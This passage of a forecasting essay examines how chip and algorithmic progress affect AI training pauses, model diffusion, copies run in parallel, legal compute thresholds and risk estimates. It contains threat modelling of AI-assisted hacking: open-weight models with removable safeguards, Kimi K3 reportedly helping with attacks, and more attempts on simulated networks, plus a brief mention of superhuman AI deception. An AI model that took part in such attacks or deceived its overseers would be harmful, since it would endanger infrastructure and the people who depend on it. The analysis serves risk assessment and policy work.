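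Catching up completely would require more than accumulated chips. Even in the third case, the largest run would have to take four times its previous share of the world's computing power. That may be possible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the operating total at the end of 2025, and found that final training runs used a minority of research compute at all three companies it examined. But a developer that put all its computing power into one run would have to stop its experiments and turn away customers.

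Money would also be a limit. If training costs have grown 3.5× a year since Grok 4, the largest run in late 2026 costs about $2.7 billion. A run 25 times larger would cost about $30 billion after two years of chip improvements. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on all its computing in 2026, according to testimony by its president that Epoch AI cites. A $30 billion run is therefore conceivable, but it would use much of a leading company's computing budget.

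Some computing power would likely accumulate during a pause because data centres take a long time to build. Epoch AI reports that companies need about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre. Many sites already under construction when a pause began would open before it ended, even if demand fell. Cancelled projects would cause a shortage later, when developers were trying to catch up. For a two-year pause that restricted only training, the second and third cases therefore seem more realistic than the first.

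Progress in algorithms could matter more than any of this. If algorithms kept improving 10× a year during the pause, effective compute would jump 220-fold in the first case, and it would take only about seven more months to reach the level that the uninterrupted trend reaches at two years. If algorithms improved 2× a year, reaching that level would take a little over a year.

A reader of the 2023 essay made a much higher estimate for a three-year pause. He assumed that chips would improve 64-fold, that algorithms would also improve 64-fold and that spending would grow eightfold, for a combined increase of about 32,000-fold. At the measured rate, chips would improve only 3.3-fold in three years. With that rate and the same growth in spending, the total would be about 26,000-fold if algorithms improved 10× a year, but about 210-fold if they improved 2× a year, so the estimate depends mainly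 on how fast algorithms improve. AI Impacts notes that some algorithmic improvements appear or help only at larger scales, so a ban on large runs would probably slow that progress.

AI laboratories paused some of their own training in 2026, but only for weeks. At a growth rate of 5× a year, training compute increases by about 13% in four weeks, which is too little to show whether developers catch up after a longer pause.

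### The search for historical precedents

If pauses normally led to rapid catch-up, there should be examples in other technologies. In 2023, a researcher looked for examples in several hundred graphs from two collections, one of 21 case studies and the other with 135 entries on costs and production. A clear precedent would show steady progress, a pause imposed from outside, and then a rapid return to the old trend because an important input had improved during the pause.

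The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to war production, and didn't properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to the old trend before stalling again.

The other candidates were weaker. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up, but the pause was technical, because the next generation needed three changes at once. Progress in particle accelerators also sped up whenever engineers found a better design. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost. Nuclear power became more expensive as regulation increased. Its supporters hope looser rules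 would cut construction costs tenfold, but extrapolating the 1960s trend would imply a millionfold reduction.

The researcher concluded that there were no good examples and suggested that governments rarely lift bans completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the experiments a year later under strict guidelines, some of which remained in force for decades.

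Readers proposed the US Navy as a counterexample. Treaties restricted warships between the world wars while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then expanded its carrier fleet about eightfold during the Second World War, counting small carriers as a fraction of large ones. But the country would have built many ships in any major war. The researcher checked tonnage records and found them too unreliable to show a trend.

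Others objected that AI differs from most technologies because compute is its main bottleneck. This objection is serious because the land speed record also depended on one input more than the rest. However, racing teams bought a negligible share of the world's jet engines, so a pause in racing didn't slow engine development. AI companies are now the main buyers of advanced AI chips, so a pause that stopped most AI work would slow chip progress. A pause that stopped only the largest training runs would be closer to the racing case.

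The search also excluded cases where growth used up an overhang without a pause, and AI may be one. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), by Steve Newman, argues that the ingredients for the current boom existed before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Vast amounts of text were digital, and most office work was done on computers. AI computing capacity has since grown about 1,000-fold, doubling roughly every five months on average. Newman puts the current doubling time at seven months, which is what one would expect if the easiest capacity to convert was converted first.

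### The shortage of 2026

In 2026, AI companies had too few chips to meet demand. Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4× a year, while rough measures of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, were growing about 10×. Extrapolating from heavy use at companies such as Meta, Epoch also estimated that software engineers worldwide could demand 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. For long prompts, the top of that range is eight times what Nvidia's Blackwell chips could supply.

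These comparisons are uncertain because Epoch doesn't know how large the models behind the token counts are, prices changed during the period, and work that once needed large models keeps shifting to small ones. But prices and company behaviour also point to a shortage. Rental prices rose about 30%, and even four-year-old H100s became more expensive to rent. Anthropic reduced usage limits at busy times. Albergotti reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) that leading developers feared they had spent too little on compute.

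The shortage means that few chips are idle, but it doesn't rule out an overhang. A developer with a much more capable model could move chips to it from less valuable work. A shortage would also support chip sales during a training pause, because companies would still want to run existing models for more customers. Chips would therefore be more likely to accumulate during the pause, but catching up afterward would be more expensive. A 30% rise in rental prices cancels about eight months of improvement in price-performance.

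There is also less spare industrial capacity to convert to AI use than in 2022. Second Thoughts cites one analyst's forecast that AI will use 69% of the world's memory production in 2027. Taking over the remaining 31% would raise AI's memory supply by less than half, and any larger increase would require new factories. Growth in the computing power sold each quarter may be slowing further, although Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips sell in volume.

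### A new chip without a pause

A chip that suddenly made computation much cheaper could create a training overhang without any pause. Recent chip generations have improved too little to do that. Even the unusually large 91% gain in computation per dollar in 2025 is matched by less than five months of growth in training compute.

A cheaper chip doesn't always cause a sudden jump. At Google's own cost, its TPU v6e delivers far more performance per dollar than the average chip, yet in Epoch AI's data it received less than 3% of spending at the end of 2025. A company with a far better chip has little reason to sell it cheaply, especially in a shortage. If a chip did ten times the work of a GPU but cost eight times as much, buyers would get only 25% more work per dollar.

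Supply would limit a jump even if the price were low. A developer that wanted a cluster 25 times as powerful as Colossus 2, or about 37 million H100-equivalents, would need 3.7 million chips if each equalled ten H100s. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the order would take more than a year of Broadcom's entire TPU output. If each chip used a kilowatt, the chips alone would need 3.7 gigawatts. A completely new design would take longer, since the technologies in the historical comparison usually needed years to go from demonstration to large-scale use.

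Whether a new chip created an overhang in training or in inference would depend on software. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results reliably, and developers have built their tools for this around GPUs and TPUs. Many new designs are better suited to inference. Developers could use them to run more copies of a model at once long before they could use them to train a larger one.

A software discovery would face fewer of these obstacles. If a new method made existing models much more capable without much extra training, a developer could install it within days on chips it already controlled. If there is no pause, such an improvement is a more plausible cause of a sudden jump than a new chip.

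## How cheaper and different chips change who can cause harm, and how much

Even without a sudden jump, cheaper computing can make harm more likely by giving more people access to dangerous systems, and more severe by letting each user run more and faster copies.

### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that reaching a given level of AI performance costs less each year, so more groups can afford it. The performance effect is that the same budget trains a better model each year. They write the performance p that a developer gets for i dollars as

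p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves with better chips, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Improving either function produces both effects.

Wider access doesn't automatically let small developers catch up, because of the performance effect. By the time a small company can afford to train last year's best model, the largest developers have a better one. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest developers to encounter most dangerous capabilities first. That would give them time to warn governments and build defences, for example by using their own model to find and fix software flaws before anyone with a weaker model exploited them.

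This head start helps only if the developer notices the danger. Without careful testing, a developer may release a model and learn what it can do at the same time as everyone else. The advantage also shrinks if a task has a performance ceiling, a point beyond which a better model is no more useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits reached 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress made little difference. If a moderately good model is enough for some attack, a developer with a much better model may have no advantage except the ability to run more copies.

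In some fields, defence is harder than attack even when the defender has the better model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where a very capable protein model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Some biological tools also need little computation to train. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Many groups could already afford that much, so cheaper chips hardly change who can build such tools.

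A developer's head start ends early if it publishes its model's weights or someone steals them. Others can then use the model without paying to train it.

### What a training run costs

To see how much of the access effect comes from chips, suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak), and renting a chip costs $2 an hour.

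10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

If price-performance improves 1.49× a year, the same run costs about $19 million after five years. Many more companies and most governments could then afford it, but individuals and small groups still could not.

Better algorithms could cut the cost much further. Based on its index of AI capabilities, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Its other estimates range from 2× to 50×. The table shows the cost of matching the original model with cheaper chips alone and with two rates of algorithmic progress added.

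| Years later | Better chips only | Chips and 2× algorithms | Chips and 6× algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | $139 million | $139 million |
| 1 | $93 million | $47 million | $16 million |
| 3 | $42 million | $5.2 million | $190,000 |
| 5 | $19 million | $590,000 | $2,400 |

The last figure is hard to believe because it assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate for five years and that everyone has the best methods and data. All the figures leave out the cost of staff and failed attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), most of the compute OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments. A group copying a known design could skip some of these experiments, but not all.

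The same assumptions give the length of the leader's head start. If two developers have fixed budgets and equal access to chips and algorithms, the delay before the poorer one catches up with the richer one's current model is

delay = ln(budget ratio) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would have to wait 11.5 years to train the same model if it relied on better chips alone. If algorithms also improved 6× a year, the delay would be 2.1 years. If chips then improved about 3× a year instead of 1.49×, the delay would fall only to 1.6 years. An error in the hardware forecast therefore has a fairly small effect on when a small developer could train a given model.

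In practice budgets change, and the largest developers have raised theirs faster than others. Pilz and colleagues note that these developers can also keep their algorithms secret and design their own chips. If the leader's training compute grows 5× a year while that of a developer with a fixed budget grows 1.49× from better chips, the ratio of their compute grows about 3.4× a year. The poorer developer still reaches any fixed danger level eventually, but by then the leader is much further ahead.

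### How quickly capabilities spread

Measured delays are much shorter than two years, mainly because people don't have to train the models they use. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a single top gaming card, which cost under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. Epoch cautions that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay on real tasks may be longer.

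Better gaming cards explain little of this. The card in Epoch's comparison, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, a third more than its 2022 predecessor. At 4 bits per parameter, EXAONE 4.0 takes up about 16 GB and would fit on either card. Developers' progress in getting more ability out of small models mattered more.

Today's strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are far too big for one gaming card. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2.6 fills about 500 GB, or the memory of 16 such cards. Most people would have to rent a server to run one. Cheaper chips could lower the rental price, allowing more people to use the model and to use it more heavily.

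The best open-weight models are also closer to the frontier. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January they had trailed closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much compute to train as GPT-5, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Some open models may also have learned from the outputs of stronger ones, which would mean they needed less training compute than their abilities suggest.

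The delay in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. It reports that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and almost seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the delay at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the next version. The two organizations use different tests, so the results don't show whether the gap has widened since July.

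A short delay can still mean a large difference in ability if the frontier is moving quickly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reports that when the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

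AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare. A few months is enough to patch many known flaws but not to replace old equipment. Once an open model is released, it can't be withdrawn, because people have copied it and can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI concluded in its review of 2025 that frontier capabilities were likely to become widely available and unrestricted within a year. The release of weights therefore matters more to a risk estimate than the cost of training.

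### How many copies, and how fast

Once people have a model, hardware determines how many copies they can run and how fast each one works. *AI 2027* gives the best-known estimate of this kind. In its supporting forecast, Dean projects that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute.

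Dean starts with the company's total compute, which averages 15 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027. Six percent of that is 900,000, which he rounds to a million. He assumes the company has specialized inference chips, each with the computing power of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200. The company therefore needs 10,000 of these chips, which together can read 7.2 million terabytes a second.

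Copies in this calculation can share one set of weights, but each has its own cache. To write one token for every copy, the chips must read the weights once and all the caches, so

tokens per second = B ÷ (W + n × c)

B is the bandwidth of the chips that hold one set of weights, W is the size of the weights, n is the number of copies sharing them and c is the size of each cache.

The same chips can run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. Dean works through an example of each, with 1,000 chips and a model of 10 trillion parameters, which takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter. In the first, each chip holds its own set of weights and serves 440 copies, whose caches take up 25 GB each, or 11 TB in total. The chip must read all 16 TB of weights and caches to write one token for every copy. It reads 720 TB a second, so each of the 440,000 copies across all the chips writes 45 tokens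 a second. In the second, every ten chips share one set of weights and serve only ten copies. Each copy then writes about 1,350 tokens a second, but the 1,000 chips run only 1,000 copies.

By late 2027, Dean expects algorithmic progress to have shrunk the model to 2 trillion parameters, or 1 TB. His detailed table then gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, fewer and slower than the million copies in his summary. The formula gives almost the same result as the table if groups of four chips each serve 240 copies:

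2,880 ÷ (1 + 240 × 0.025) ≈ 411 tokens per second

The summary's figure is harder to reproduce. A million 25 GB caches total 25,000 TB, so even if reading the weights took no time, the chips could generate at most 288 tokens a second for each copy. Dean equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second. Even 500 tokens a second, which is slightly slower, would require caches below about 14 GB. A smaller model might have caches that small, so the summary's figure is possible, but the table's is safer to use.

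The table lists the inputs to the estimate and what determines each of them.

| Input | Value for late 2027 | Determined by |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI computing power | 100 million H100-equivalents | Hardware and spending |
| Leading company's share | 15% to 20% | Competition and investment |
| Share used to run AI researchers | 6% | The company's choice |
| Bandwidth per H100-equivalent | Twice that of an H100 | Chip design |
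| Model size | 2 trillion parameters | Algorithms |
| Cache for each copy | 25 GB, implied by Dean's example | Model design and length of context |

Rubin has about nine times an H100's Total Processing Performance (TPP) but only about 6.6 times its bandwidth. A million H100-equivalents of Rubin chips would therefore read about 2.4 million TB a second, and the copies would run at a third of their speed on the specialized chip. Shrinking the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion makes 600,000 copies only about 1.6 times as fast, because the chips mostly read caches rather than parameters, so an error about bandwidth changes this estimate more than an equally large error about model size.

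Dean's total for bandwidth looks reasonable given newer data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the memory bandwidth of all AI chips had reached 70 million TB a second by March 2026 and was growing 4.1× a year. At that rate it would pass 800 million TB a second by the end of 2027. Dean's 6% of a 15% to 20% share is about 1% of the world's total, or roughly 8 million TB a second. So the company might have enough bandwidth even without specialized chips, because the world will probably have more chips than Dean expected.

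Arithmetic throughput would also be close to its limit. A million copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model, each writing 500 tokens a second, would need about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second. That is half the 4-bit peak of a million H100-equivalents, and half is at the upper end of the share of peak that well-tuned systems achieve. The most speculative assumption, though, is that a model of this size could be superintelligent at all.

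### What more copies add to an attack

Extra copies of an AI model help with hacking because many of the steps are digital and an attacker can retry them. The attack on AISI's main simulated network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens on this network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. For $10,000, an attacker could make about 217 attempts with GLM-5.2.

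If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

More computing power matters most once a model can occasionally succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 217 attempts give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. If chips became 2.2 times cheaper over two years, the same money would buy about 480 attempts and raise that chance to 99%. If each attempt has only a 0.01% chance, the same change would raise the overall chance from 2% to 5%. If the model can't do one of the necessary steps at all, extra attempts don't help. This may be true of GLM-5.2, which stalled at about step 11 of the 32.

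Software improvements will probably increase the number of attempts an attacker can afford more than hardware improvements will, because better chips explain only a small part of the fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Real attacks are harder to repeat than simulated ones. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

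Faster AI could make an attack more severe by leaving defenders less time to react. An AI running at 50 times human speed would do 20 hours of human thinking in 24 minutes, though the attacker would still have to wait for the network and for programs to run. Defenders can use fast AI too, and the largest companies can run many more copies than most attackers, but this helps a hospital or small business only if someone installs the resulting fixes.

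So far there is no sign that wider access has led to more harm for ordinary people. Polls for Epoch AI in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced cyber incidents. But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would probably miss a rare attack on a power grid or a large company.

In biology, AI can now provide more than knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now do better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But extra copies of a model still can't make cells grow faster, obtain materials or do the practical work. If planning took three months of a year-long project, even a million copies couldn't shorten the project to less than nine months. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly predicts that, across science in general,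 the physical parts of research will advance less than the digital parts by 2030.

These physical steps make it harder to turn more computing power into more attacks, but they don't limit the damage from an attack that succeeds, because a pathogen can spread without further help from AI. For biology, a risk estimate should therefore depend more on how many people can get expert help than on how many copies of an AI model each of them can run. Better laboratory robots would make the number of copies matter more, because software could then do more of the physical work.

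### How legal thresholds age

Several laws use compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York use 10²⁶ in their laws on frontier AI. These thresholds stay fixed as computing gets cheaper. At the prices in the earlier example, a training run at the EU threshold costs about $14 million now and would cost about $1.9 million after five years of better chips.

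More models will cross the thresholds as a result. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, with 61 in its low scenario for 2030 and 528 in its high one. Most of that range comes from assumptions about spending and the number of developers, and hardware price-performance has much less effect. The counts leave out lesser-known models and later versions of the same model, so a regulator could face many more.

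Capable models can fall below the EU's training-compute threshold. GPT-4 (2023) took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, which is below it, although it scores over 20 points higher than GPT-4 on the Capabilities Index. The EU can still designate a model below the threshold, but it would first have to identify the model by other means. Training compute also doesn't reflect any ability a model gains from doing more computation when someone uses it.

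Moving the threshold can't solve both problems. To cover only models near the frontier, it would have to rise about 5× a year as the largest training runs grow. To keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, it would have to fall about 6× a year as algorithms improve. After two years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 900. The rising one would suit rules for the leading developers, while the falling one would soon cover so many small models that it would be impractical to enforce.

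Fixed export limits also become outdated as chips improve. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), and its rules take memory bandwidth into account too. If the limit on each chip stays fixed while the best chips improve, a country that can buy only permitted chips falls further behind. The limit also begins to cover ordinary products as they get faster, and the 2023 limits already applied to a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. Access depends on enforcement as well. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

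Units designed for GPUs can also measure other chips poorly. Even among GPUs, a limit on TPP alone doesn't distinguish the H100 from the H200, which has better memory. A limit on external memory bandwidth could fail to cover a chip that keeps its weights in built-in SRAM. For analog chips, regulators would first have to agree on what counts as an operation.

Most proposals for revising the rules would update the compute thresholds or add other tests. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to raise thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models. The EU's law lets the European Commission change its threshold, and California's requires a state agency to recommend updates every year. Raising a threshold to a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover only about 11 notable models a year by 2030 in Epoch's median scenario, but it would stop covering older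 models that were still dangerous. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could also require developers of large models to test for dangerous capabilities, and monitor the largest deployments.

A regulator could measure chips by how many AI agents they can run, as Artificial Analysis does in its benchmark. This measure would compare GPUs with other architectures better than peak speed does. But a legal limit would need a standard workload, and the regulator would have to replace that workload whenever developers changed how they build and use AI systems.

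## Combining the views in one risk estimate

The slowest and fastest views of chip progress differ almost a hundredfold in how much computing a dollar will buy by 2036. A forecaster who uses only one view will report too narrow a range. The published models of AI timelines mostly follow one hardware path at a time, and comparing them shows roughly how much the choice of path matters.

### Hardware in existing models

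Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as the biological anchors model, estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It bases the compute needed on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years and level off after a total gain of 6 orders of magnitude by 2100. As a check, she listed gains that could add up to 144-fold over 20 years: 3-fold from transistors, 6-fold from designing chips for AI, and three doublings as chips get cheaper once their designs settle.

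When Hadshar tested this model with the superforecasters' predictions, the chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to around 2090. Hardware explains only part of the change. Between 2025 and 2050, compute becomes about 1,000 times cheaper if its price halves every 2.5 years and about 70 times cheaper if it halves every 4.1 years, a 15-fold difference. The difference in spending is much larger. The superforecasters' figures imply a largest training run of about $300 million in 2050, whereas Cotra's projected spending passes $200 billion.

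The superforecasters also disagreed with the model itself. With their inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, they put the chance at 3.75%, although they used a definition based on economic growth.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to 100%. In the model, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times. Davidson caps hardware research at 1% of world GDP and limits FLOP per dollar based on the energy efficiency of chips. Progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research. In the median result, the doubling time for FLOP per dollar falls from 3.1 years a decade before full automation to 0.3 years one year before it. The model includes some delay before new chips reach production,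 but a doubling every four months is hard to reconcile with the time it takes to make and test a chip.

Davidson varied each parameter and listed the seven that most affected the speed of this transition. The compute needed to train AGI came first. Lowering its median from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP moved the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2034. The returns to hardware research weren't among the seven.

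Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, also links chip progress to research spending. It starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware and has a ceiling of 10²³, with a range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. It multiplies the growth rate that research alone would produce by

(log H_max − log H) ÷ (log H_max − log H₀)

H is the current price-performance, H₀ is its starting value and H_max is its ceiling. Growth begins to slow immediately and falls to half the research-driven rate when half of the orders of magnitude between H₀ and H_max remain.

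The ceiling has little effect at first but more later. If research-driven growth stayed at the model's initial 27.5% a year, price-performance would rise about 10-fold in ten years with the lowest ceiling and 13-fold with the highest. Over 25 years, it would rise about 80-fold and 270-fold. The central ceiling is probably about ten times too high, because Epoch AI calculated it from the efficiency of 4-bit operations but took the starting value from an H100 doing 16-bit ones. Correcting this would lower the ten-year gain by only about 6%.

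*GATE* has an even wider range for the ceiling on software efficiency, from a 50-fold gain to a 10⁸-fold gain. In a review that Epoch AI published, Ryan Greenblatt praised how the model represents AI revenue funding new chip factories, but he was unsure how it handles the falling returns to software research near its limits.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the newest of the four models and comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*. It takes compute growth from a separate forecast and models how AI speeds up software research, but not how it speeds up chip research. Dean's earlier projections for the group imply that total computing power will grow about 1.7× a year after 2027, down from 2.25×.

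The model relies partly on the trend in AI's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that this horizon grows in proportion to compute, so halving compute's growth rate would halve the horizon's. If chips improved 1.2× a year instead of 1.49×, and spending on training kept growing 3.5× a year, the growth rate of training compute would fall by about 13% on a log scale. A horizon that had doubled every four months would then double every 4.6 months. The evidence for this relationship is limited because the experiments covered only two older model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

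None of these models estimates the probability of harm. Davidson notes that his model can't predict when AI will become superhuman at deception or whether a misaligned system would kill people. Estimating risk from a hardware forecast therefore takes further steps.

### A procedure

1. Fix the harm and the year. "During 2036" and "by the end of 2036" are very different questions. If the yearly risk rose steadily from 1% in 2026 to 6.7% in 2036, the chance of at least one such event from 2027 to 2036 would be about 29%.
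2. Choose the hardware quantity that matters most for that harm. Training compute matters for when a new capability first appears, cost per task for how often an attacker can try, and speed for how long defenders have to react. If the harm depends on how many people can get expert help, then access matters most.
3. Write down a few hardware scenarios and give each a probability, so that they add up to 100%.
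4. Estimate the probability of harm in each scenario, including what algorithms and safeguards would probably be like in that world.
5. Multiply each harm probability by the probability of its scenario and add the results.
6. Change one assumption at a time to find out which matters most.

In the second step, a single number can mislead. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that timeline models use only FLOP/s per dollar. That measure is acceptable for estimating training costs, but the number of agents a dollar can run would be a better measure for agents with long contexts.

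Scenarios are most useful for assumptions that could lead to very different futures. Epoch AI used them this way to project how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, getting about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. It represented uncertainty about hardware price-performance as a range within each scenario, which makes sense for a forecast only two years ahead.

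The fourth step is the hardest because hardware affects safeguards as well as attacks. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* notes that faster AI progress leaves less time for safety research. The same testing rules may therefore work less well if chips improve quickly.

### A worked example for 2036

Suppose the harm is an AI-assisted cyberattack in which a group with a fixed budget shuts down part of a power grid during 2036. The cost per task then matters most, because it determines how many attempts the group can afford. For simplicity, assume that this cost falls as fast as chips improve and that 2026 is the starting point.

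The example uses three scenarios. In the first, weighted 35%, price-performance grows 1.2× a year, about the pace the superforecasters expected. In the second, weighted 50%, it grows 1.49× a year, the current trend. In the third, weighted 15%, it follows that trend and a new substrate adds a further tenfold gain. The weights are illustrative, and 15% is generous for a new substrate given how long such technologies have taken to mature.

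With these weights, the median gain is 54-fold, the arithmetic mean is about 110-fold, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 36-fold. Nearly three-quarters of the arithmetic mean comes from the least likely scenario.

To turn compute into risk, the example also assumes that the yearly probability of the attack is 1% at 2026 prices and triples each time compute becomes ten times cheaper. These numbers are also invented, but tripling lies between the extremes for repeated attacks. The probability wouldn't rise at all if the AI couldn't do a necessary step, and it would rise nearly tenfold if each attempt had a tiny chance of success.

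| Scenario | Weight | Gain by 2036 | Probability of harm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown (1.2× a year) | 35% | 6× | 2.4% | 0.8 points |
| Trend (1.49× a year) | 50% | 54× | 6.7% | 3.4 points |
| Trend plus new substrate | 15% | 540× | 20% | 3.0 points |
| Combined | 100% | | | 7.2% |

It may seem simpler to put the average amount of compute into the same rule, but a 110-fold gain gives 9.4%, which is too high. Each extra unit of compute adds less risk than the one before, so the huge gain in the third scenario raises the average amount of compute by more than it raises the average risk. The geometric mean gives 5.5%, which is too low, because risk rises by more percentage points with each successive tenfold gain. In general,

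average of risk(compute) ≠ risk(average compute)

unless risk rises in a straight line with compute. Mathematicians know this result as Jensen's inequality.

Using the average gain can also underestimate the risk. Suppose the attack has a 1% chance with any gain below 300-fold and a 30% chance above it. The correct combined probability is about 5%, since only the third scenario exceeds 300-fold. The average gain is 110-fold, so using it would give only 1%.

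The table shows how the 7.2% changes when one assumption changes.

| Change | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| New substrate at 5%, trend at 60% | 5.9% |
| Slowdown at 45%, trend at 40% | 6.8% |
| New substrate gives a 3-fold gain, not 10-fold | 5.9% |
| Risk doubles with each tenfold gain | 3.3% |
| Risk rises fivefold with each tenfold gain | 22% |
| Starting risk of 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Starting risk of 3% | 22% |

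The assumptions about harm affect this estimate far more than modest changes to the hardware weights do. Better evidence on how often attacks succeed, and on how that rate changes with more attempts, would improve the estimate more than another study of chip prices. Hardware would matter more if we knew for certain which scenario will happen, because the estimate could then be anywhere from 2.4% to 20%, depending on the scenario.

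Each scenario also has its own uncertainty. With nine years of past data, the error formula for trend forecasts gives a 90% range of about 9-fold to 330-fold around the 54-fold gain. Averaging over that range raises the harm probability in the trend scenario from 6.7% to about 7.7%, and raises the combined estimate to about 7.7% as well. But the range already covers much of the gap between the scenarios, so a forecaster who adds it in full should narrow the scenarios to avoid counting some of the uncertainty twice.

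### Common errors

A forecaster can easily count the same gain twice, once as hardware and once as algorithms. If a model moves from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, a chip can do at least four times as many operations a second, and each answer may cost a quarter as much. Recording the extra speed as better hardware and the lower cost as better algorithms would turn a fourfold gain into a 16-fold one. Similarly, the historical trend in the price of AI performance already includes cheaper chips, so multiplying it by the chip trend would overstate three years of progress about 3.3-fold.

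The opposite mistake is to assume slower hardware progress but leave algorithmic progress unchanged. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats spending on compute as also driving algorithmic progress, which it estimates at about 3.5× a year. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to training compute, the 13% slowdown described above would leave algorithms about 2.3-fold behind the original trend after five years, in addition to a 3-fold gap in chip price-performance. That is probably near the upper end of the effect, since some software improvements need little compute to discover.

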